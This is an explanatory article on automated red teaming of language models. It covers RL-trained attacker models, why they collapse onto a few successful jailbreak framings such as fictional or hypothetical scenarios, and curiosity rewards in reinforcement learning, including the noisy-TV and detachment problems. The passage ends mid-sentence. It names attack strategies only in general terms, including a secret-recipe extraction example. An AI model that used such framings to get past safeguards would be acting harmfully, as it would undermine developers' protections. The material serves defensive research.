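# Novelty rewards in automated red teaming: when the search finds meaningless variation instead of new failures

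## What is novelty-seeking adversarial search, and why is it used?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. Attacks on language models are mostly questions, instructions or whole conversations meant to make a model produce something its developer has tried to prevent. People still write many of these by hand. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes them, often hundreds of thousands at a time. Novelty-seeking adversarial search is the variant in which this second model gets extra reward for attacks unlike those it has already tried.

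Developers use automated red teaming on products that people already rely on. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using it to find and patch exploits against an agent that browses the web for users. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a much larger effort, in which OpenAI trained an attacking model and used its attacks to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads).

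Researchers add a novelty reward because automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, they often reuse known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. A useful attacker has to avoid both faults, which is hard largely because fixing one can easily cause the other.

### Attacker, target and judge

The basic arrangement goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. An attacker writes test inputs, a target (the model under test) replies, and a judge, which may be a trained classifier or another language model, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. In their main experiment, the attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters; the target was a chatbot built on Gopher; and the judge was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive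 replies. They prompted the attacker with only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million distinct questions without anyone writing them by hand, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

The 3.7% is an attack success rate, the share of attacks or attack goals for which the judge reports a failure. These two shares can differ widely, because an attacker with eight tries at each goal can reach nearly every goal even when most of its attacks are unsuccessful. Neither share measures variety, since a thousand copies of one working attack would score 100%.

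### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

A rate of 3.7% is low, so the obvious next step is to train the attacker on its results with reinforcement learning. This treats the attacker as a policy, which here means a probability distribution over the texts it might write. Each text gets a reward, for example 1 if the judge reports a failure and 0 if not, and training makes texts with higher rewards more likely.

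Researchers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the combined objective in this form:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker, π₀ is the same model before training, and E[r(x)] is the average reward over the attacker's texts x. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, as the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over those same texts. The weight β sets how much reward the attacker must gain to offset a given divergence. Because π₀ learned from ordinary human writing, the penalty keeps the attacks near ordinary language and away from gibberish.

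Suppose first that β is zero and that a thousand different attacks all work every time. An attacker earns an average reward of 1 whether it spreads itself evenly over the thousand or only ever writes the first. Repeating one successful attack forever is therefore an optimal policy. It is one of infinitely many, and Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective gives no reason to prefer any of them.

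That alone would only make narrowing permissible. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect it. In their simplified model, the push that training gives to an outcome is the margin by which it beats the average reward, multiplied by its current probability. Say that one working attack makes up 10% of the attacker's output and another makes up 5%, while everything else fails. The average reward is 0.15, so both attacks beat it by 0.85. The first gets a push of 0.085 and the second only 0.0425, although they are equally good. The commoner attack pulls ahead, which makes its next push larger still. (The effect weakens as failures become rare, because a success then hardly beats the average. How far it goes in a real training run is something one has to measure.)

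The KL penalty counters this pressure, but a weak penalty may not be enough. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which succeed. The original model produces the successful three with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Ideally, training would remove the failures and keep the proportions, giving 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Real models can seldom match this ideal exactly, so the example compares two imperfect candidates. One stays close to the ideal mix and fails 7% of the time. The other fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The objective favours the varied candidate when β is large, but the repetitive one when β is small, because its extra five points of success then outweigh its distance from the original model. Calculating from the formula with these numbers puts the switch at a β of about 0.06.

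Perez and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2022. They had added the penalty to stop training from collapsing onto a single high-reward text, and they tested it at several strengths. With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as a set written by paid human adversaries.

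Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, found that increasing the penalty restored some variety but made the attacker considerably less effective, since it ties the attacker to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. They also noted that neither term in the objective rewards new attacks. An attacker can therefore remain somewhat random and still cycle through the same few successful attacks. To address this, they added a novelty reward for attacks that differ from the history, the stored earlier attacks.

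### How much attackers narrow in practice

To say that attacks have narrowed, one needs a measure of how alike two texts are. Most recent work uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a specially trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meaning should lie close together. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common origin. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows a and b point the same way:

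cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) have similarity 1, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) have similarity 0.71. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The average distance between all pairs of attacks in a set measures the set's spread.

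In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this measure, among others, on AdvGRPO, a system that trains attackers with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO compares each attack with others written for the same goal and reinforces those that did better than the group. The attackers became strong, but they also settled on a few framings. Even when the goals were quite different, the trained model almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or a crime novel.

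The researchers tried two remedies that act on token entropy, the attacker's randomness in choosing each next word or piece of a word. The first was a bonus for keeping entropy high in the opening tokens of an attack, where the attacker tends to choose its strategy. The second, OPEFO (on-policy entropy-flow optimization), rebalances the training updates so that entropy stays level overall. They trained three attackers, identical apart from the remedy, for 200 steps each against a fixed target (GPT-4.1), and sampled eight attacks per goal.

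| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| SelfBLEU (shared word sequences; lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance between attacks on one goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed almost nothing. The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points, and a somewhat stronger bonus made the attacker incoherent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they judged most of the gain in variety to be superficial. The attacker had replaced the crime novel with a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but it still presented every request as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario. They concluded that the collapse happens at the level of strategy, and that a remedy would need a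 signal defined at that level.

The narrowness of the attacks may have limited how much the target learned from them. In separate runs, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the target and the attacker together, so that each adapted to the other. In the run with the larger of two attackers, the target's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell by three quarters, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had written in a quite different style, it fell by only about two fifths, from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the narrow attacks explain the gap, though they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

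The reward for success may not have been the only cause. AdvGRPO also rewarded the attacker, at half weight, for the quality of its prompts. Part of that score depended on following a given set of strategy instructions, which could have caused some of the sameness. Tava (2026) removed this complication in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by giving the attacker 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and by describing no strategies in its instructions.

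Tava made three runs. In each, the attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) went through 24 updates and the target (Phi-4-mini) through 12, with two attacker updates before every target update. The KL weight was low, at 0.005. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it did not train on, and Tava scored these against an untrained copy of the target, so that changes in the target's defences could not affect the result. The measure of variety, which Tava calls attack diversity retention, is a ratio:

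ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

Here d(b, u) is the mean cosine distance between pairs of valid attacks on request b after u updates, d(b, 0) is the same quantity for the untrained attacker, and both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. The measure compares only attacks on the same request, so that differences between requests don't count as variety in the attacks.

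| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at the end (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Retention, matched for length | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) |
| Requests where the first attack succeeded, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Mean attack length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Successful attacks with a hypothetical or fictional framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

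All three attackers lost well over a third of their initial spread while becoming far more successful. In Run 1, though, the spread first rose to 1.41 times its starting value and stayed above it for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 times its starting value after the second update. Someone who stopped either run early would have concluded that training on success makes attacks more diverse.

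Length is a possible confound, because the attacks grew longer in training and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings. This was already true of the untrained attacker, whose longest pairs were about a fifth closer together than its shortest. Tava therefore sorted the pairs into three length bands and compared the trained and untrained attackers within each band. The loss shrank from about 38% to about 30%. The attacks still clearly narrowed, since all three intervals lie below 1. But each interval extends slightly above 0.75, so the length-matched figures do not firmly establish the loss of a quarter that Tava had set as the criterion before training. The matching is also rough, because the top band has no upper limit and in two of the runs held nearly all of the trained attacker's pairs.

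The runs have other weaknesses. Tava decided when to stop after looking at intermediate results, which can make the intervals look better than they should, and did not do a comparison run with a different reward or a fixed target. The AdvGRPO study in the first table did use a fixed target, and its attackers also ended up with a few framings. I would put more weight on the agreement between the two studies than on either alone.

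### Wording, strategy and failure mode

In Tava's table, Runs 1 and 3 finished with the same retention, but about four fifths of the successful attacks in Run 1 used one kind of framing, while those in Run 3 were spread over four kinds, none with more than a third. The framing labels are crude because an embedding model assigned them and nobody checked them by hand. Even so, they suggest that two attackers can lose the same amount of embedding spread and still differ a good deal in how many strategies they have left.

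An attack can be new in different ways. In a harmless example, the owner of a cooking assistant has told it to keep one soup recipe secret. A user asks for a bedtime story in which a chef recites the recipe, and the assistant complies. If the user next asks for a fairy tale in which a cook recites it, only the wording is new, which is called surface variation. If the user instead asks for a French translation of the recipe, the strategy is new, meaning the general approach the attack uses to try to make the target fail.

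The failure mode is what went wrong inside the assistant. The assistant may protect the recipe only against direct questions, in which case the story and the translation exploit the same gap, and one repair would stop both. It may also lose track of its owner's instruction in very long conversations. That is a second failure mode with its own cause, and no number of stories and translations in short chats would reveal it. Strategies and failure modes do not match one to one, so the number of strategies is at best a rough guide to the number of failure modes.

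Developers mostly want to find failure modes, because those are what they can fix. Perez and colleagues asked for diverse test cases "to catch diverse failure modes". Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, still warn that an attacker trained against a general safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even though the classifier can recognise many other kinds of harm. Such an attacker could keep a high success rate while endlessly rewording its prompts.

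A novelty reward has to measure how new an attack is, and the easiest measure to compute compares one text with another. That measure does not necessarily rise when the attacker finds a new strategy or a new failure mode, so the reward may encourage new text without encouraging either of these.

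## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

The gap between what is new and what is useful is older than automated red teaming. Researchers met it when they trained agents to play games and find their way through mazes. (An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes what follows.) In such tasks the reward is often rare. An agent may earn nothing until it reaches the exit of a maze, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a second reward, which the agent computes for itself when it meets something unfamiliar:

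total reward = task reward + β · curiosity reward

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts. Rewarding curiosity often works well, but it can fail badly if the environment contains a stochastic distractor, a source of endless unpredictable but useless observations. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures, so researchers also call this the noisy-television problem.

### Curiosity as prediction error

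The simplest curiosity reward pays the agent for being wrong. Before each action the agent forecasts what it will observe next, and afterwards it earns the squared distance between the forecast and the observation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this form:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, and f is the model that makes the forecast. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers called its features, much as an embedding does for a text. The agent keeps training f on what it observes, so familiar events become predictable and stop producing a reward.

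Suppose a room contains a lamp and a screen, each with a button. The lamp's button always gives a brightness of 1, while the screen's gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent starts by forecasting 0.5 for both, and each press of the lamp's button halves its error for the lamp. For the screen, 0.5 is already the best possible forecast, and it is off by 0.5 every time.

| Press | Reward from the lamp | Reward from the screen |
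|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.0039 | 0.25 |
| Total over 100 presses | 0.33 | 25 |

At the first press nothing distinguishes the two buttons. After a hundred presses the screen has paid about 75 times as much, and an agent that maximises this reward will keep pressing it. No amount of training helps, because the squared error cannot fall below the variance of the outcome itself. (The fading of the lamp's reward can also cause trouble, known as detachment, when it leaves an agent with no reason to return to a promising place.)

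Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get stuck on an event it cannot learn to predict, even if the event is not truly random. A weak learning algorithm, a forecasting model that is too small, or a partial view of the surroundings can leave the same permanent prediction error.

Despite this flaw, the reward performed well in their study. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, on curiosity alone, with no signal that a game had ended, and used the game scores only to measure the results. The better of their two main versions outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained at a larger scale discovered 11 levels. Curiosity probably works well in these games because their designers already reward players for reaching new things. Dying, for example, sends the agent back to the start, which it can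 predict well, so a curious agent tends to stay alive.

### The television in the maze

The choice of φ decides which errors count. Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and did not change during training. No option met all three conditions for certain, so they compared four:

- **Raw pixels** lose nothing, but they are hard to forecast, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error.
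- **Random features** come from a neural network that keeps its random starting weights. They never change, but they may miss something important.
- **Variational autoencoder features** come from a network trained to compress images. They keep most of the information, including some of the noise, and shift as training goes on.
- **Inverse-dynamics features** come from a network trained to work out, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. They should capture what the agent can affect, and they also shift during training.

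Pixels did badly everywhere, and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable. Inverse-dynamics features and random features performed similarly, with inverse-dynamics features doing better in 55% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues used both in the television experiment.

The agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time.

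Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but in some of the longer runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The experiment does not explain these recoveries. An agent may have occasionally found the goal by accident and received a reward large enough to compete with the novelty reward from the television. If so, the outcome depends on β and on how hard the goal is to find by accident, and an agent with no task reward could not recover this way.

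They built the television because they had not noticed the problem in the games themselves. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues later found a natural case in the Atari game Bank Heist (*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, 2021). The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on curiosity with inverse-dynamics features learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' positions or the explosions.

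This behaviour happened to score well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. As the score rose, the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

### Who holds the remote control?

Inverse-dynamics features solve part of the problem. They work against a television that flickers by itself, because its picture changes in the same way whatever the agent does and so doesn't help identify which action the agent took. The features can therefore leave the picture out, and the agent no longer gets a reward for errors in predicting it.

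If the agent has the remote control, a change of picture becomes the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the features have to carry enough of the picture to show that it changed. The agent controls when the picture changes, but the next picture is still random. Features that record what the agent can affect will therefore include both the timing and the random content. This is called action-dependent noise, and the television in the nine-room maze produced it.

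*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested two kinds of noise in a three-room maze. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the other, the noise was action-dependent, and a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it chose to stand still. The existing curiosity methods tested explored less in the noisy versions, and action-dependent noise reduced exploration the most. Action-dependent noise is also more relevant to an attacker that writes text, because the attacker can add random padding to its own prompts at any time.

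### Forecasting something that is never random

The weakness of inverse-dynamics features led to random network distillation, usually shortened to RND. It drops the forecast of the next observation altogether. A fixed network f* with random weights turns each observation s into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that list:

r_t = ‖f̂(s_t) − f*(s_t)‖²

The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the second network has nothing random to predict. If a television has ten channels, the second network will learn the outputs for all ten, and the reward from watching will fade even though the order of the channels remains unpredictable.

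This argument holds only if the pictures repeat. If every press brings a picture the agent has never seen, every press counts as new and the reward may not fade. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs from a large collection. Random network distillation (RND) did better than pixel prediction without this distraction, but both got trapped with it.

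Le, Do and colleagues (2024) made the test harsher in *Beyond Surprise*. Their agent carried the television while it searched a maze for a red box, so it could watch from anywhere, and every picture was fresh white noise. Over five runs, an agent with no curiosity reward averaged about 0.85 out of a possible 1, which was better than an agent using RND.

Their own remedy stores the agent's past prediction errors and rewards only errors that another network cannot reconstruct from the stored ones. The idea is that white noise keeps producing the same sort of surprise. The remedy raised the average to about 0.9, slightly above that of the agent without curiosity. But when they compared the rewards at seven selected moments, the noise still brought a higher reward than the sight of the red box.

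### Subtracting the noise

Another approach keeps the forecast and estimates how much of its error is unavoidable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues start from a standard breakdown of the average squared error:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their true average. Bias is how far off the model's forecasts are on average, and variance is how much the forecasts depend on the particular data the model saw. More experience can reduce the variance but not the noise, and the agent observes only the total error.

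They therefore train a network with two outputs, a forecast ŝ and an estimate σ̂² of the noise around it. For one number in the observation, the training loss is:

loss = ½ · (s − ŝ)² / σ̂² + ½ · λ · log σ̂²

Raising σ̂² reduces the penalty for a forecasting error in the first term but increases the second term, so predicting high noise lowers the loss only where the network's errors are large. The curiosity reward is the squared error minus η · σ̂², averaged over all the numbers in the observation. In the room with the lamp and the screen, the network would learn σ̂² = 0.25 for the screen. With η = 1, the reward for pressing the screen's button would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

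Subtracting noise worked well in the method's developers' own tests. One test used grid worlds of four and six rooms, where a useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The agent that subtracted noise visited almost as many places as it did without the distraction, while an agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer. In Mario and Space Invaders, the method beat pixel forecasting, inverse-dynamics features and RND when the distraction was present, but RND and inverse-dynamics features did better without it. In Bank Heist, the method made the car cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

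The method assumes that the network can separate random noise from errors the agent could learn to avoid, but the loss does not guarantee this. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error, whatever caused that error. If the noise estimate adjusts faster than the forecast, the method will subtract learnable errors too, and the reward for a hard but learnable event will disappear too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may be inexact and that the noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where a curious agent most needs them.

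Hou and colleagues got much weaker results when they compared the method with their own. In a driving task described below, the method covered 33% of the possible states without noise and only 13% with noise. Researchers seldom tune baselines as carefully as the methods they propose, so these figures may understate how well it works. They do suggest that the method needs adjusting to each task, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues used different values of λ and η in different environments.

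### Paying for improvement

Another option is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Pressing the screen's button never improves them, so the agent gets no reward for it, and no one has to estimate how random the screen is. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the first proposed solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, was to reward the agent when its prediction errors fall over time.

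Hou and colleagues revived it in 2025 as Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent updates its forecasting model at regular intervals. After each step it computes the logarithm ε of the current model's average squared error on the new observation. A second model, g, learns from recent records how large this quantity was before the last update. The reward is the difference:

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

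Here o_t is the observation and a_t is the action. Because of the logarithm, the reward measures proportional improvement. When the lamp's error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, the agent earns log 4, or about 1.39, and it earns the same amount when the error falls to 0.0156. The screen's error stays at 0.25, so the agent earns zero reward from it.

It might seem simpler to keep a copy of the old model and run it on the same observation. Hou and colleagues argue that a single comparison can come out negative even when the agent has learned something, and that averaging with g prevents this. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the idealised reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and zero when there is none. (They describe the reward as rising steadily with information gain, which is more than a lower bound establishes.)

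The clearest test used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good curiosity reward should end up equal for both. Learning Progress Monitoring brought both rewards to zero after about 150 training steps. Subtracting the noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random digits.

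In the three-room maze, which had 2,176 places to visit, the method's results were as follows:

- It visited 1,434 places on average with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the action-dependent noise, the best result in both cases.
- Across all three versions it averaged 1,348, which is 95 more than the next-best method.
- These figures imply about 1,269 in the version without noise, slightly below the 1,276 of a rival that rewards distance from places already visited.

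The agent explored about 165 more places with a noisy wall than without one. The wall is very unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably reflects chance variation between runs. A lead of 95 places is therefore weaker evidence of a real advantage.

The driving task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives averages over five runs for the methods this section explains. ("Ensemble disagreement" pays the agent when several forecasting models differ.)

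| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Inverse-dynamics features fell from second place to last, as one would expect when the agent holds the remote control. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but without noise it trailed four of the six other methods, by as much as 15 points. Its lead with noise is also uncertain because its range overlaps with that of ensemble disagreement. The reported spread is about 15 points for Learning Progress Monitoring and 5 for ensemble disagreement.

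The results in Atari games were similar. When Hou and colleagues added action-dependent noise, the method's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The competing method that scored highest in Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the method began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

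Rewarding progress depends on progress showing up quickly. If an agent needs a thousand observations before it starts to learn an event's pattern, the event will look like noise until then. This may be one reason the method does worse when there is no noise to avoid, although Hou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Paying for information

Ensemble disagreement uses a similar idea. The agent trains several forecasting models from different random starting points, and its reward is the variance of their forecasts. The forecasts differ where data are scarce. If an outcome is random but the agent has seen it often, the forecasts should converge to the same average, such as 0.5 for the screen, and the reward should vanish. The disagreement estimates information gain, which is how much an observation would reduce the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work.

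Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address a flaw in this reward. Their agents plan by imagining sequences of 15 steps inside a learned model of the environment. Ordinary disagreement scores each step separately, so a plan can collect the full reward 15 times for visiting the same uncertain corner. Conditional information gain (CIG) pays for each step only to the extent that it adds something to the earlier ones:

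r_t = log(K_tt + n − kᵀ K̃⁻¹ k)

Here K_tt is the disagreement among the models at step t, and n is an estimate of the noise. The list k measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at step t matches that at each earlier step. K̃ contains the same comparisons between pairs of earlier steps, with n added on its diagonal. The last term is the part of the disagreement at step t that the earlier steps account for.

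In a two-step plan where each step has a disagreement of 1 and n is 0.1, the first step earns a reward of log 1.1, or about 0.10. If the second step involves an unrelated uncertainty, k is 0 and it also earns 0.10. If it repeats the same uncertainty, k is 1 and the bracketed term falls to 1 + 0.1 − 1/1.1 = 0.19, which gives a reward of −1.66. That is not far above the −2.30 for a step on which the models agree completely.

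Joseph and colleagues tested seven methods on twelve tasks without task rewards, running each method five times per task. Five of the tasks had a "noisy TV", a source of random change that the agent could trigger. In the grid worlds, for instance, the otherwise useless "drop" action gave the floor new random colours or, in one task, recoloured an orb. On the three grid worlds with this distraction, success fell to almost zero for RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity and three other methods. Only CIG and plain ensemble disagreement kept succeeding, and CIG did better on all three. On a randomly chosen task of the twelve, CIG had at least a 79% chance of beating any one of the other methods.

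It did not win everywhere:

- On a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, without noise, a method that rewards spreading out over many different states succeeded about twice as often.
- On a simple tabletop task, plain disagreement and RND both reached full coverage sooner.
- On a button puzzle with a television, the best method multiplied disagreement by a reward for novelty within the current attempt. Joseph and colleagues say they cannot explain this result.

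They also tested only short imagined plans. The computation required grows with the cube of the plan's length, and they expect the errors of a small ensemble, such as their five models, to build up over longer plans.

More fundamentally, the ensemble itself may not reliably protect an agent from noise. Joseph and colleagues describe CIG and plain disagreement as immune to the television "by construction", because models that have seen enough noise agree about it. But in their own experiment with a four-legged robot in a maze, plain disagreement did worse when the agent could recolour the walls at random, although CIG kept nearly all of its coverage. Plain disagreement also lost a third of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' driving task, and it did no better than having no curiosity reward with the endless white noise that Le and colleagues used.

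A possible explanation is that the models need time and familiar inputs before their predictions agree. When an agent looks at white noise, its models have to predict from a picture none of them has seen before, and models trained from different starting points can easily differ there. Disagreement is still the safest of the older rewards in these comparisons, but how well it protects against noise depends on the noise and on how much of it the models have seen.

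### Information that is worth having

All these remedies aim to stop rewarding the agent for what it cannot learn, but they don't account for whether what it can learn is useful. A television that played a very long film in a fixed order would be perfectly learnable, and an agent rewarded for progress or information could spend a long time memorising the film.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the increase in an ideal agent's expected reward due to what it has observed. Watching television may provide a great deal of information that has zero value. Ruling out an empty part of a maze has positive value because it leaves less to search.

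An agent cannot usually compute this value, since it would need to know in advance what the information is good for. Lidayan and colleagues instead propose limiting how much curiosity can ever pay. The agent keeps a running measure Φ of how much it has discovered, which can only rise and has a fixed maximum, and earns a bonus for changes in it:

bonus_t = γ · Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For curiosity about how the environment works, Φ could be the best accuracy that the forecasting model has reached on a fixed set of test cases. With γ = 1, an improvement from 60% to 70% gives a bonus of 0.1, and an agent that starts at 60% can receive at most 0.4 in total. Watching the television cannot keep raising the accuracy, so the agent eventually stops receiving bonuses for it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that with such a bonus,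 the behaviour that maximises the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best behaviour for the task itself.

An example with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, illustrates the difference. When Φ was the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus, then settled on the correct lever. When the bonus instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving the correct lever for others because it could keep earning the bonus by varying its pulls.

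The guarantee covers where the agent ends up but provides little assurance about how quickly it gets there. The designer also has to choose Φ. If the fixed test cases included scenes from the long film, the agent would still earn some reward for memorising them, but only up to the limit.

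## How does a curious agent lose promising places?

A curiosity reward has to fade as things become familiar, or the agent would never move on. But once the agent has used up the reward along a route, it may have no reason to take that route again, even if it leads somewhere the agent has never been. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) named this problem detachment in *Go-Explore*.

It is easiest to see with a reward based on counting visits. A common count-based bonus is:

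r(s) = 1 / √n(s)

Here s is a state, such as a square in a maze, and n(s) is the number of times the agent has been there, including the current visit. The first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts help little in a video game, where the same picture seldom appears twice, so researchers often use the error of random network distillation (RND) as a rough substitute.

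### Two corridors

Suppose an agent starts every attempt, or episode, at a junction between two corridors of ten squares each. Each square takes a precise series of moves to cross, so random wandering rarely gets far. The agent earns the bonus once per square per episode.

Over its first 100 episodes, the agent gets five squares into the West corridor. Then a few random moves take it East, where every square is new and earns a reward of 1. It learns to reach the end of the East corridor and goes there 100 times.

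| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Squares visited so far | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bonus for one more visit to each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus for walking through all of them | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Bonus available in the unvisited squares | 5.0 | 0 |

A full trip West would now earn 5.5, while a trip East would earn 1.0. But the agent has never collected the 5.0 in the West, so it has no evidence that this reward exists. Based on the rewards it has collected, East looks twice as good.

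The East bonus keeps shrinking, and after about 400 trips it is down to 0.5 as well. By then the agent may no longer be able to go West, because training a neural network on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent would have to relearn the first five squares for about a tenth of the reward it originally got for them.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) defines detachment as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. The agent stops visiting such an area too early, despite evidence, such as a low visit count, that it could lead to something new. This can happen even without a second corridor to draw the agent away. As *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out, an agent can use up the reward near the edge of the unexplored region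 without ever taking the actions that lead past it.

An obvious remedy is to let the bonus grow back. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent did this in 1990 by increasing the bonus with the time since the last visit. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent could then use up the restored bonus and drift away again, repeating the same cycle endlessly.

A bonus can also rise again unintentionally, because the network that computes it can forget too. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) measured RND's reward on one recorded episode of the Atari game James Bond, at moments when the agent was about to die. The reward was lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but by 100 million it had risen again because old scenes had started to count as new. This is only one recording from one game, but it means a neural novelty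 reward is not a reliable record of where the agent has been.

### Failing to get back

An agent may have every incentive to return to a distant place and still fail to reach it. Most agents explore by taking some random actions, which can throw them off a route they know. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment.

If a route takes 100 precise actions and one wrong action ruins it, an agent that replaces 5% of its actions with harmful random ones will complete the route only 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). Cutting the share to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent does very little exploring once it arrives. Starting with many random actions and reducing them during training has a similar drawback, because the agent can reach the distant place only after it has mostly stopped exploring.

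### Return first, then explore

Go-Explore deals with both problems by separating the return from the exploration. It keeps an archive, a store of the states it has found, and repeats four steps:

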